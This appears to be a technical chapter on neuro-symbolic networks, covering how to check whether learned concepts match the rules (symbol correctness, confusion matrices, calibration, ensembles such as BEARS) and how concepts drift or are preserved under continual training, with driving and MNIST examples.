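The length of training is the most plausible explanation. If Li and colleagues used all 60,000 MNIST training images, their network received about 28,000 updates, compared with about 1,600 in the rerun. An untrained network gives each digit a probability of about 0.1, so the penalty is 0.1 for "not a 9" and 0.9 for "a 6". The weight τ therefore first moves towards the wrong alternative. It can turn back only after the labelled nines have taught the network to read rotated sixes as nines, which raises the penalty for "not a 9". Five passes may be too few for this to happen. Li and colleagues describe their dual variables as converging gradually towards the intended values.

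The mix of images may also matter. The rerun used one unlabelled six for every labelled image, whereas only about one MNIST image in ten is a six. More sixes mean more pressure from the rule early on, when τ still favours suppressing "9".

Longer training alone isn't enough, since the semantic loss, DeepProbLog, DL2 and primal-dual training also all failed in the original experiment. Running the 2026 setup for 60 passes while recording τ for the unlabelled sixes would show whether the dual variables needed more time or depend on some other detail of the original experiment.

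## Measuring what the trained concepts mean

A network can satisfy a rule almost perfectly while recognising none of the objects the rule is about, as the unlabelled sixes showed. An engineer therefore has to check the concepts themselves. The checks range from counting violations, which takes almost no effort, to training the whole network several times.

### The criterion: symbol correctness

Bembenek and Murray (2024), in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, call the property that matters here *symbol correctness*. A network is symbol correct on an input if the concepts it passes to the rules are the true ones, and *output correct* if its final answer is right. If the rules are right, symbol correctness on an input guarantees output correctness, but a network can be output correct without being symbol correct. For example, a network that adds handwritten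 digits could read a 3 and a 5 as two 4s and still output 8.

The two networks give different outputs when the rules change. If an engineer replaces addition with subtraction, the symbol-correct network gives −2 for this pair without further training, while the other gives 0.

The definition applies to one input at a time, so an engineer can report the share of inputs that meet it. This is a strict measure. If each of the 21 BDD-OIA concepts were right on 95% of frames, with independent errors, all 21 would be right at once on only 34% of frames. Bembenek and Murray point out that for rules such as XOR, nobody can establish symbol correctness from the labels alone, however accurate the network is. Checks without concept annotations can therefore find faults but can't rule them out.

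### Rule violations on new data

The easiest check is to run the network on new images and count the outputs that break a rule. ROAD-R is the best-known example. Its detectors give each box in a video frame a set of labels, chosen from 41 agents, actions and locations. Of its 243 rules, 214 forbid two labels from occurring together. Two others require every box to have an agent and every agent except a traffic light to have a location.

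Giunchiglia and colleagues measured the share of outputs that break at least one rule, the average number of rules broken per output, and the share of rules broken at least once. They also varied the threshold above which a label counts as reported. For all six detectors, more than 90% of outputs broke a rule even at the most favourable threshold, 0.1, and the share reached 99% at a threshold of 0.9.

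Reporting fewer labels leads to more violations, probably because two of the rules require something to be present. A detector that reports every label breaks 214 rules per output, and one that reports nothing breaks only those two, but in both cases 100% of outputs are invalid. The percentage of invalid outputs can't distinguish these cases, so an engineer should also record the violation rate for each rule.

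A detector's detection score doesn't predict how often it breaks the rules. RCGRU scored higher than C2D but broke more rules per output. When Giunchiglia and colleagues added the rules to both the loss and the output of RCGRU, the violation rate fell from at least 92% to zero, but the detection score rose only from 30.78 to 31.81 out of 100.

If the system enforces the rules by construction, the count of violations in its final outputs will be zero whatever the concepts have learned, so the engineer should count violations among the raw concept outputs instead.

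### How often each premise fires

To detect vacuous satisfaction, the engineer can count how often the model's predictions make each rule's premise true, which requires no annotation. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists one of the ROAD-R rules as "If an agent pushes an object then it is a pedestrian". If a detector never breaks this rule but also never reports "push object", the engineer should investigate why.

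For a rule with alternatives, such as "stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light", the engineer can count how often each alternative is the only reason for stopping. If red lights account for nearly every stop in a city full of pedestrians, something is wrong.

To interpret these rates, the engineer needs a rough idea of how common each concept really is. Even then, the check misses errors that leave the rates unchanged. If pedestrians and red lights are about equally common, both premises will still fire about as often as they should in a network that swaps the two concepts.

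### A confusion matrix for 200 frames

Suppose a driving system scores 98% on its labels. It derives the action from the concepts, so it never breaks the driving rule. An engineer annotates 200 new frames and compares the true concepts with the predicted ones:

| True concepts | Predicted: neither | Red light only | Pedestrian only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (100 frames) | 98 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
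| Red light only (50) | 1 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian only (40) | 1 | **37** | 2 | 0 |
| Both (10) | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 |

The action is wrong in only four of the 200 frames. In two the car stops on an empty road, and in the other two the network misses the only reason to stop. The network is therefore output correct on 98% of the sample. But in 37 of the 40 frames with a pedestrian and no red light, it predicts a red light and no pedestrian. All its concepts are right in 150 frames, so it is symbol correct on 75%.

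The premise check would already have suggested a problem, because the "pedestrian" concept fires on 3 of 200 frames, although pedestrians appear in 50, and a red light is the only reason given for 97 of the 100 stops.

Accuracy for a single concept is less informative than the confusion matrix. The network is right about "pedestrian" on 153 of the 200 frames, or 76.5%, but a network that never reported a pedestrian would score 75%. The F1 score for "pedestrian" is 0.11, because the network finds only 3 of the 50 pedestrians. The F1 score for "red light" is 0.75, even though the network raises 39 false alarms, 37 of which are pedestrians. An F1 score can show that a concept is poor, but the engineer needs the matrix to see what the network has confused it with.

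### How many frames to annotate

If a network makes an error on a share e of the relevant frames, the chance of seeing no error in n of them is (1 − e)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the engineer needs roughly n = 3/e. Only frames that contain the object are relevant to the question of how often the network misses it, so rare concepts require many more random frames:

| Share of pedestrians missed | Frames with a pedestrian | Random frames, if 2% contain a pedestrian |
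|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 250 |
| 10% | 29 | 1,450 |
| 5% | 59 | 2,950 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,950 |

A reasoning shortcut usually produces a high error rate on the concepts it affects, so a small sample often reveals it. In the example, the network misses 94% of pedestrians, so checking two frames that contain a pedestrian is enough to reveal the problem. Checking frames where the network predicts a red light also works well here. About 40% of those predictions are wrong, so a random sample of six has a 95% chance of including an error.

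Proving that an error is rare takes much longer. Fifty pedestrian frames without a mistake are compatible with a miss rate of almost 6%. An observed error rate of 10% on 200 relevant frames means a true rate between about 6% and 14%. These figures assume that the frames are independent, which consecutive frames from one video are not.

### Concept quality on benchmarks

The rsbench suite provides tasks with known concepts, so researchers can make these measurements without collecting annotations. It also measures *concept collapse*, which is 1 minus the share of available concept values that the network ever uses. F1 and collapse both range from 0 to 1. Bortolotti and colleagues trained two hybrid systems on labels alone, ten times each.

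| Task | System | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums (MNIST-EvenOdd) | DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Digit sums (MNIST-EvenOdd) | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Shapes and colours (Kand-Logic) | DeepProbLog | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Shapes and colours (Kand-Logic) | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Synthetic driving (SDD-OIA) | DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
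| Synthetic driving (SDD-OIA) | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.81 |

The first row is the clearest case of good labels with bad concepts. The collapse measure fails in the fourth row, where the network used every available value and still got most of them wrong. The overview by Marconato and colleagues makes the same point about networks that swap concepts without merging any. Collapse also misses the fault in the 200 frames above, because the formula counts a value as used if the network predicts it even once. All four combinations appear in those frames, so collapse is zero.

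### Changed rules and unusual combinations

Another check is to apply a different rule to the same concepts. Under the ambulance's emergency rule, the network in the example would stop on only 3 of the 50 frames with a pedestrian. The engineer needs no new annotations, because the correct action under the new rule follows from the concepts already marked.

Bortolotti and colleagues ran such a test on SDD-OIA, whose generator renders street scenes from chosen concepts. With the emergency rule, DeepProbLog's label F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.62, and that of Logic Tensor Networks fell from 0.82 to 0.72. DeepProbLog lost more even though its concept score was slightly better. The results vary too much between runs to rank the two systems, but there is good reason not to expect the average concept score to predict the drop in label F1, because the drop depends on whether the network confuses the particular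 concepts that the new rule separates.

Testing a network on combinations it has not seen in training can expose wrong concepts, even when the rule stays the same. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, tested networks on the digit pairs that MNIST-Half leaves out of training. Label accuracy fell from at least 90% to barely above zero, while concept accuracy fell only from about 43% to about 40%. The networks misread the digits as before, but on the new pairs their errors no longer cancelled out to give the correct label.

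Passing such a test rules out only confusions that would have changed an answer. For example, if the new rule treats pedestrians and cyclists alike, passing gives no evidence that the network can tell them apart.

### Leakage through soft scores

A confusion matrix uses yes-or-no predictions, but the rules often receive probabilities. These probabilities can carry information about the label beyond what the concept's name describes, which researchers call *leakage*.

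Suppose a fallen tree blocks the road, and the rules have no concept for it. The training label is "stop", because the driver stopped. The network can fit this label by using "pedestrian" and "red light" together as a signal for fallen trees, giving each a score of 0.3. Neither score exceeds 0.5, so the confusion matrix records both concepts as correctly absent. But the inference layer computes the probability of "stop" as 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, so the car stops.

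There are two simple tests for this. The first rounds every score to 0 or 1 before applying the rules, which changes the action in the example to "go". A drop in label accuracy after rounding suggests leakage, although uncertainty about a distant traffic light can have the same effect. For the second, more specific test, the engineer takes annotated frames with no pedestrian and no red light and checks whether the scores still predict which of them are labelled "stop". If they do, the scores contain information other than the two named concepts.

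Leakage can occur more easily in *concept bottleneck models* because they learn the step from concepts to label instead of taking it from written rules. A learned step can give a large weight to the difference between concept scores of 0.05 and 0.2, a difference that would hardly matter under a fixed rule.

### Disagreement among retrained networks

An engineer without concept annotations can train the network several times from different random weights and compare the concepts. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, networks that fit the labels optimally must agree on the concepts if the task has no shortcuts. Disagreement between such networks therefore proves that the task has shortcuts. Agreement doesn't rule them out, because every run may reach the same wrong solution.

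An XOR experiment gives an idea of how many runs this takes. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained 20 networks that read each bit separately. All 20 learned the labels, but 11 of them read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. At that rate, two networks would agree about half the time, which would hide the problem, but five would all agree only about 7% of the time.

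The usual measure is the entropy of the networks' average concept probabilities. For one yes-or-no concept, this entropy is zero if all networks are certain and agree, and ln 2 (about 0.69) if they split evenly. It also rises when the individual networks are unsure, so a blurred image can look like an ambiguous concept. Comparing the networks on clear images helps to distinguish the two.

### What to track at every checkpoint

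Once the annotated frames exist, every check except retraining takes seconds or minutes. At each saved checkpoint, an engineer should record the violation rate of the raw outputs, the firing rate of each premise, the confusion matrix on a fixed set of annotated frames, and label accuracy under at least one changed rule. If "pedestrian" fires on 25% of frames at one checkpoint and 5% at the next, the concept is disappearing, even if label accuracy stays at 98%.

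Choosing the checkpoint that scores best on these frames inflates its score, so the final measurement needs a second annotated set. The leakage tests can wait until the engineer has chosen a checkpoint. Retraining is worth the computation once before deployment, and again when the rules or the training data change.

### Making the network uncertain about ambiguous concepts

If the data leave a concept ambiguous and there is no budget for more annotations, the next best option is a network that assigns the concept low confidence. Ordinary training doesn't produce this. On BDD-OIA, for example, DeepProbLog assigned high confidence to concepts with an F1 score of only 34%.

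Researchers measure the mismatch with *expected calibration error*. They group predictions by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. A network that is 95% confident and right 40% of the time has an error of 55%. On MNIST-Half, the error was about 70% for concepts but 1% to 2% for labels, so a user could not have detected the concept mismatch from label confidence.

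BEARS trains several concept extractors one after another and averages their concept distributions. Each new extractor maximises

log-likelihood of the labels + γ₁ × (difference from the ensemble's average) + γ₂ × (entropy of its own concepts)

where γ₁ and γ₂ are weights that the designer chooses. The first term keeps the labels right. The second pushes the new extractor towards a different explanation of the same labels. One extractor may read pedestrians and red lights both as "red light", and another may read both as "pedestrian". Their average gives each name a probability of one half for either object, while "green light", on which they agree, stays certain.

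The table shows the concepts' calibration error in percent, averaged over five runs. The ordinary ensemble also averages several networks but doesn't push them towards different concepts.

| Task | System | Single network | Ordinary ensemble | BEARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | DeepProbLog | 69 | 64 | 37 |
| MNIST-Half | Semantic loss | 71 | 64 | 38 |
| MNIST-Half | Logic Tensor Networks | 70 | 69 | 36 |
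| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 84 | 79 | 58 |

The gain over the ordinary ensemble is convincing evidence that the push towards different concepts matters. The error on real driving images is still large, at 58%, though it depends on how the concepts are grouped. For the concepts that determine whether the car goes forward or stops, it fell from 75% to 14%. On MNIST-Half, BEARS was uncertain about every digit except 0. If the networks read each digit separately, the training sums also determine the 1, so the uncertainty about it was unnecessary.

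The uncertainty also helps in choosing what to annotate. On a task with coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues started from ten labelled red squares and requested labels for the objects with the most uncertain concepts. Concept accuracy exceeded 90% after 50 requests when they used the uncertainty from BEARS, but levelled off at about 75%, no better than choosing at random, when they used that of a single network. The drawback is that training time grows with the number of extractors, usually five to ten.

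*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025), from van Krieken's group, achieves a similar effect with one network. The network starts with every concept hidden and reveals them step by step, taking into account those already revealed. For an ambiguous "stop" frame, it might first reveal "red light" as true or false with equal probability. It would then reveal "pedestrian" as false if "red light" is true, and as true otherwise, so the car stops either way. The overview reports that this method matches or improves on BEARS in calibration. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* limits the method to tasks whose rules have an efficient circuit or whose outputs split into separate parts.

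### The dispute over independent concepts

Most hybrid systems predict each concept independently, given the image. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues argued in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) that this assumption makes networks overconfident and unable to represent several valid options at once.

The driving rule shows why. If r and p are the probabilities of "red light" and "pedestrian", the probability of "stop" is 1 − (1 − r)(1 − p). This equals 1 only if r or p equals 1, so a network can't give "stop" a probability of 1 while leaving open which of the two concepts is present. With r = p = 0.5, the probability of "stop" is only 0.75. BEARS avoids this because it averages whole combinations of concepts, not r and p separately.

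In their 2025 reply, Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires used the traffic-light experiment described earlier to argue that the overconfidence came from training without examples that break the rule. Without such examples, the independent networks predicted that both lamps were dark for every input. Even with them, a single network that chose among all four combinations did worse than the independent ones. It recognised the forbidden combination, but for every input that obeyed the rule, it gave most of the probability to the same allowed combination. The two researchers also argued that independence doesn't limit a language like DeepProbLog, since a programmer can build any dependency from additional independent random facts.

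Van Krieken's group replied a few months later, in the paper with the XOR experiment. They pointed out that the traffic-light task has no shortcuts. The label "rule broken" occurs only when both lamps are lit, so it identifies lit lamps, and the dark ones can be inferred from that. This leaves no ambiguity for a network to express. XOR is ambiguous, but a network that reported each bit as 0 or 1 with equal probability would give each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, so half the total probability would fall on combinations with the wrong label.

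They also proved that independent concepts can express an ambiguity only if it leaves some concepts completely fixed and the others free to vary in every combination. "Green light" in the driving example meets this condition because it doesn't appear in the rule, but such cases rarely matter. They agreed that additional random facts in DeepProbLog can create dependencies, but replied that a program with such facts no longer makes the independence assumption, and that the programs in standard benchmarks don't contain them.

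Their experiments suggest that dropping independence is not enough. They compared an independent network with a *sequential* one, which predicts the second concept given the first. They also tried an *even-split loss*, which rewards equal probability for every combination that gives the right label. The table's values are percentages, and all the networks in it had a label accuracy above 99%.

| Network and loss | Traffic lights: concept accuracy | Calibration error | XOR: concept accuracy | Calibration error |
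|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, semantic loss | 99.9 | 0.2 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Sequential, semantic loss | 99.9 | 0.1 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Sequential, even-split loss | 88.8 | 15.0 | 51.0 | 10.2 |

With the semantic loss, the sequential network was as overconfident on XOR as the independent one. The even-split loss made the sequential network suitably uncertain on XOR but less accurate on the traffic lights, where the data determine the concepts.

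Each side is right about its own task, since independence does no harm when the labels determine the concepts, and the proof shows that it usually prevents a network from expressing the ambiguity when they don't. The choice therefore depends on the number of shortcuts, which an engineer can often compute before training. If there are none, independent concepts with the ordinary loss are better. Otherwise, an ensemble can keep the concepts independent within each member, which lets it keep the existing circuits, and express the ambiguity through the differences between members.

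## Keeping rules and concepts in place when training continues

A driving system that passes every check today may fail them after its next update. Engineers usually keep training a deployed system as new data arrive, and sometimes also change its rules.

A constraint layer or an inference layer keeps applying the rules during further training, but a penalty has to stay in the loss for every later round. Neither approach keeps the concepts from changing meaning.

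### How an update can erase a concept

Suppose the driving network has learned its concepts correctly, and engineers continue training it on motorway footage, which contains no pedestrians. If r and p are the network's probabilities for "red light" and "pedestrian", the loss on a frame labelled "go" is −ln[(1 − r)(1 − p)], and its derivative with respect to the pedestrian logit is p. Training on each of these frames therefore lowers the logit a little, even when p is only 0.01. In the city data, frames with pedestrians raised it again, but nothing in the motorway footage does.

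If training changes only the constant part of the logit, which is the same for every frame, 10,000 motorway frames lower that part by about 2.4, with a step size of 0.1 and p starting at 0.01. A city frame that used to get a pedestrian probability of 0.82 now gets 0.29, so the car no longer stops for that pedestrian. Accuracy on the motorway stays the same, and the inference layer still applies the rule correctly, but to the wrong concepts. Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities *catastrophic forgetting*.

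Changing the rules can cause an error even if the weights stay the same. The extractors that merged or swapped pedestrians and red lights were harmless until the ambulance's emergency rule treated the two differently.

### Why replaying labels preserves a shortcut

The usual remedy for forgetting is *experience replay*, which stores some old examples with their labels and mixes them into the new training data. In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) studied how this affects hybrid systems over a sequence of tasks in which the objects, labels and rules may change, but each concept keeps its meaning.

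DeepProbLog provably fits the labels perfectly if and only if, for every example, it gives all its probability to concepts compatible with the label and the rules. Replayed labels impose the same condition on old examples. A shortcut that met this condition before still meets it, so replay provides no gradient to correct the concepts.

Replay can even let a correct concept turn into a wrong one. Suppose the store contains a frame with a pedestrian and no red light, labelled "stop":

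| | Pedestrian | Red light | Label loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| After the update | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.046 |

The network now calls the pedestrian a red light, and its loss on the replayed label has fallen slightly.

One of the paper's examples uses pairs of coloured objects, labelled by whether their colours match. The first task contains only grey and red objects, and the second only green and blue ones. A network can classify green objects as grey and blue objects as red and still label every pair correctly in both tasks, because no pair contains both a grey and a green object. Telling ten colours apart requires comparing all 45 pairs of different colours, but five tasks with two colours each provide only five.

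### Concept rehearsal step by step

The paper's own method, COOL (for "concept-level continual learning"), stores the old concept predictions as well as the labels. It works as follows:

1. While training on a task, it also trains on the correct concepts for a small number of annotated examples.
2. It stores a random sample of the images seen so far. With each image it keeps the label and the concept probabilities that the network gave at the time.
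3. It keeps the rules of each earlier task, because an old label makes sense only under the rules that produced it. "Stop" at a red light would be wrong under the ambulance's emergency rule.
4. During the next task, it draws stored examples for each training step and adds this term to the loss, averaged over them:

α × KL(new concept probabilities ‖ stored ones) − β × ln P(stored label)

The designer chooses the weights α and β. KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all concept combinations, where p is the new probability and q the stored one. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. For the frame in the table it rises from 0 to 5.0, so the change that label replay slightly rewarded now carries a large penalty.

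A theorem supports this choice. After t tasks, the average loss over all of them is at most

(1/t) × current loss + ((t − 1)/t) × (old network's loss on earlier tasks + γ × total change in concept probabilities)

where γ is a constant that depends on the architecture, the rules and the data. The bound holds whatever the rules of the individual tasks are. It covers all the old data, though, whereas the store holds only a sample. It also covers only the tasks seen so far, so it gives no protection if the old concepts were wrong and a later rule exposes them. Rehearsal would then preserve the error, which is why the first step needs annotations.

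### What rehearsal achieved in 2023

Marconato and colleagues first tested a case without shortcuts. A network learned to add two digits in nine stages, starting with the sums 0 and 1 and ending with 16 and 17, so the small digits disappeared from the later stages. They compared DeepProbLog, which had no concept annotations, with a concept bottleneck model, which had annotations for 10% of the examples but did not receive the rule of addition. Both reached about 96% label accuracy when they trained on all the data at once.

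DeepProbLog ended at 6.9% and the bottleneck model at 11.7% when trained in stages without protection, so the rule alone did not prevent forgetting. With experience replay, the scores were 44.3% and 13.3%, and with COOL they were 71.9% and 38.0%. Rules therefore help a great deal once something else preserves the concepts, probably because further training can overwrite a learned final layer but leaves a written rule unchanged. The best result is still 24 points below training on everything together.

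The other two tests allow shortcuts. The first starts with the four even sums of MNIST-EvenOdd and continues with all sums of two odd digits. In the second, CLE4EVR, the network decides whether two 3D objects share a colour, a shape, both or neither. It has five stages, each of which introduces two new colours and two new shapes. DER++, the strongest label-based baseline in the table, replays both the labels and the network's earlier label scores. All systems use DeepProbLog, and the values are percentages correct after the last stage.

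| Test | Examples with annotated concepts | Method | Labels | Concepts | Labels on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1% | No protection | 57.5 | 49.2 | 12.9 |
| Digits | 1% | DER++ | 76.8 | 49.0 | 5.9 |
| Digits | 1% | COOL | 67.9 | 77.7 | 53.2 |
| 3D objects | none | DER++ | 85.5 | 11.1 | 23.2 |
| 3D objects | none | COOL | 70.7 | 8.5 | 25.6 |
| 3D objects | 1% | No protection | 43.5 | 19.9 | 27.9 |
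| 3D objects | 1% | DER++ | 83.0 | 20.9 | 32.4 |
| 3D objects | 1% | COOL | 83.2 | 85.9 | 91.1 |

An engineer who compared only label accuracy on the digit task would choose DER++, which misreads about half the digits. Its 49% digit accuracy is what a network would score by reading every odd digit correctly and every even digit as odd. The paper describes such a solution, which reads 0 as 5, 2 as 7, 4 as 9, 6 as 1 and 8 as 3, yet still gets all four even sums right.

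For the 3D objects, 1% means only about 12 annotated examples per stage. DER++ also had these annotations, but its concept score of 21% is close to what a network would get if it recognised only the colours and shapes of a single stage. Without annotations, COOL did no better than the others, which is to be expected because it preserves whatever the network has learned. The last column can be misleading because every unseen combination of 3D objects has the label "neither", so a network that always gave that answer would score 100%.

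The comparison omits the simpler option of keeping the annotated examples and continuing to train on their concepts. Sixty images would cover all five stages. Without this baseline, it is hard to tell how much of COOL's advantage comes from rehearsing the network's own predictions. However, COOL needs little more storage than ordinary replay, since the images take up almost all the space.

### Keeping the concepts fixed

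More recent methods avoid forgetting by not retraining the concepts. In *Hybrid Learners Do Not Forget*, Banayeeanzade and Rostami (2025) train an object detector once and then freeze it. For each new class, the system stores a graph of the objects and their spatial relations. It classifies images from old tasks by comparing graphs and uses an ordinary network only for the newest task.

After ten tasks with simple 2D drawings, average accuracy was 71.5%, against 35.0% for experience replay and 18.2% for a network without protection. The graph comparison forgets nothing, because neither the detector nor the old graphs change. But it reached only 67.2% by itself, compared with 92.2% for a network trained on all tasks together. The system must also be told which task an image belongs to. If the frozen detector confuses two objects, further training won't correct it.

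Stable concepts can also become insufficient when new tasks are added. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) describes a model that takes in new tasks without changing its weights. After the digits 6 and 7 were added, it began to misclassify some images of a 2, although its concept outputs for them had changed by only 0.03 on average. The concepts did not distinguish those 2s from the new 7s.

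New concepts also put old tasks at risk. *Retroactive Concept Bottleneck Models for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) points out that a new concept can affect predictions for old classes that its detector never trained on. The same applies to written rules. If engineers add "stop if there is a stop sign" and train the detector only on new footage, the detector may mistake red shop signs on the old streets for stop signs.

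### Outputs change faster than what lies behind them

A network may stop producing a concept but still contain the information needed to recognise it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured this difference using an artificial grammar. In their main experiment, one symbol expands into two, each of those into two more, and so on for four levels, giving a sequence of 16. Every symbol has six interchangeable expansions. A small language model first learned from sequences that used all six, then continued training on sequences that used only three, with no penalties or new rules added.

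They measured the model's behaviour by having it generate sequences and counting how often it used a deleted expansion. They also measured its internal representations by replacing a permitted expansion in the input with a deleted one of the same meaning and checking whether the model's internal activity stayed the same.

The share of deleted expansions among those the model produced quickly fell from about half to almost zero. But the model's internal activity for deleted and permitted expansions remained similar for orders of magnitude more training steps. During that time, it could still use deleted expansions in its input to predict what came next.

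The two processes also depend differently on the learning rate η. The optimiser makes every step about the same size, η, so in t steps the weights move about ηt if the steps all point the same way, but only about η√t if their directions are random. Covering a given distance therefore takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. The measurements matched the first pattern for behaviour and the second for representations. With a tenth of the learning rate, the behaviour would take about 10 times as many steps to disappear and the representations about 100 times as many.

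A penalty for moving away from the old weights delayed the loss of the representations, and a strong enough penalty prevented it, but the behaviour still disappeared. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls all weights towards zero, could make the representations disappear sooner.

Luo and colleagues found the same order in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before step 100, and its representations of French deteriorated only after that. In code-writing models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, they found this separation only in limited cases.

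These models learned their rules from data rather than being given them as logic, and dropping the deleted expansions was the right response to the new data. The study therefore applies to hybrid systems only by analogy, because in both cases gradient steps move shared weights. If the analogy holds, outputs alone can mislead in two ways. A network that no longer reports pedestrians may need only brief retraining to report them again. It is also possible for a network to keep losing what it would need to recover after its outputs have settled. The first possibility helps with repairs but doesn't make the system safer, since the inference layer uses the outputs.

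A network's internal activity can change without harm. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained image classifiers on a series of tasks and showed them the same test images after each one. With replay, accuracy on old tasks stayed high while the internal activity gradually changed. Forcing that activity to stay the same made the networks worse at learning new tasks. It is therefore better to hold the named concepts steady and let the layers beneath them change.

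### What to freeze, what to compare and when to roll back

Before an update, engineers should save four things:

- the current weights together with the current rules, so that they can restore both at once
- a set of annotated frames that neither training nor the replay store ever uses, with enough examples of every high-stakes concept, especially those missing from the new data
- the old network's concept outputs on these frames
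- the correct action for each frame under every set of rules that a vehicle uses or will soon use

After the update, developers should run the new network on the same frames as the old one and compare the results frame by frame. Suppose 50 frames contain a pedestrian. The old network detected 47 of them and the new one detects 40, because it misses eight that the old one caught and catches one that the old one missed. If the update had made no real difference, each of these nine changes would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and the chance of eight or more losses would be 10/512, or about 2%.

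For a concept like "pedestrian", waiting for statistical proof of harm is the wrong standard. The old version should stay in use until the new one has shown that it is at least as good. The other results call for different responses:

| Result on the frozen frames | Response |
|---|---|
| Concepts and actions are as good as before, but internal activity has changed | Keep the update |
| A high-stakes concept has become worse | Roll back, then retrain with concept rehearsal |
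| The concept was already wrong before the update | Annotate it before training again, since rolling back would restore the same error |
| The concepts are right, but the new rules give a wrong action | Restore the old rules and examine the new ones |

After a rollback, briefly retraining a copy of the failed network can show how much it lost. If the copy quickly relearns "pedestrian" from a few annotated frames, the update mainly suppressed the concept. Slow relearning is harder to interpret, because in the grammar experiment relearning took longer even while the representations were still intact. In either case, the next attempt should start from the saved weights.

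## Deciding whether the network or the rule is wrong

When a prediction breaks a rule, the network may have misread the image, an annotator may have mislabelled the training data, or the rule may be false for that scene. The violation looks the same in all three cases, but each needs a different repair. If the rule is false, training the network harder to satisfy it teaches the network to misdescribe scenes that the rule's writers overlooked. If the rule is correct and the network is wrong, loosening the rule leaves the network's errors in place and makes them harder to detect.

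### Sorting violations by hand

Take the rule "whoever is crossing is a pedestrian or a cyclist". A detector breaks it by reporting that someone is crossing without reporting either a pedestrian or a cyclist. An engineer can draw a random sample of such violations from annotated frames and have a reviewer sort them:

1. The reviewer looks at the frame without seeing the predictions or the annotation, and writes down who is there and what they are doing.
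2. If this description breaks the rule, the case is a real exception.
3. If it satisfies the rule, the reviewer compares it with the annotation. A wrong annotation counts as a label error, and otherwise the network misread the frame.
4. A second reviewer looks at unclear frames. If the two disagree, the frame goes into a separate group.

Suppose a review of 200 violations gives this result:

| Finding | Violations | Example | Repair |
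|---|---|---|---|
| Network misread the frame | 130 | A pedestrian at dusk | More concept labels |
| Wrong annotation | 20 | A cyclist marked as a motorcyclist | Correct the label |
| Real exception | 50 | Someone on an electric scooter | Revise the rule |

Of the 200 sampled violations, 25% are evidence against the rule. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75/200), or about 6 percentage points, which puts the true share between 19% and 31%. A sample of 50 would have a margin of 12 points.

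This is the share of violations, not of all crossings. If the detector reported 10,000 crossings and broke the rule on 800 of them, about 200 would be real exceptions, and the rule would be false for roughly 2% of crossings. The share of violations also depends on the network. If better training removed 120 of the 130 misreadings, the 50 exceptions would make up 63% of the remaining 80 violations, although the rule would be no less accurate than before. Both shares are therefore worth recording.

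If most violations are real exceptions, the engineer should change the rule before training further. Until then, the rule should not be enforced through a constraint layer, which would make the network describe every scooter rider incorrectly. If only a few percent are exceptions, the rule can stay and the money is better spent on concept labels. Label errors should be corrected whatever their share of the violations, because training on labels that violate a rule keeps moving the network away from it.

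A share of 25% lies between these cases, so the next step is to read the exceptions. If 40 of the 50 are scooter riders, adding "or a scooter rider" to the rule leaves 10 exceptions among 160 violations, or 6%. The network then needs labelled examples of the scooter rider concept. If the exceptions have nothing in common, the rule is only usually true, and a penalty suits it better than a layer. If the car brakes only for pedestrians and cyclists, even a single scooter rider is reason enough to change the rule, because the car would not brake for that person.

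A sample of violations can miss exceptions to the rule, because a network trained with the rule may have learned to comply by reporting scooter riders as cyclists. The engineer should therefore sample violations from a network trained without the rule, or also review some crossings that comply.

### Rules as starting weights

Automatic methods for revising rules are older than deep learning. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes three steps: insert the rules into a network, refine it by training, and extract the refined rules.

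Suppose the rules are "stop if there is an obstacle or a red light" and "a pedestrian or a cyclist is an obstacle". Each concept becomes one unit of the network, and each rule becomes a set of strong connections. If "obstacle" and "red light" each have a weight of 4 and the threshold is 2, the "stop" unit computes

stop = σ(4 × obstacle + 4 × red light − 2)

where σ is the function that turns a logit into a probability. The result is 0.12 if both inputs are 0, 0.88 if one of them is 1, and almost 1 if both are. All other connections start with weights near zero, so that training can add conditions that the authors of the rules forgot. If an input for stop signs ends up with a weight of 3.9, an extraction program can group the three similar weights and write "stop if there is an obstacle, a red light or a stop sign".

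The extracted rule contains the word "obstacle" only because that was the unit's name before training. *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991) states that almost every method of rule extraction assumes "that training does not significantly shift the meaning of units", which means assuming that no optimisation drift has occurred. This assumption allows the methods to reuse the names from the original rules.

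Nothing in the training enforces the assumption that units keep their roles. If only "stop" has a label, the "obstacle" unit may come to respond to red lights as well, and the extracted rules may still read much the same. Strong starting weights make the assumption plausible when the rules are nearly right, but it becomes less plausible the more revision the rules need.

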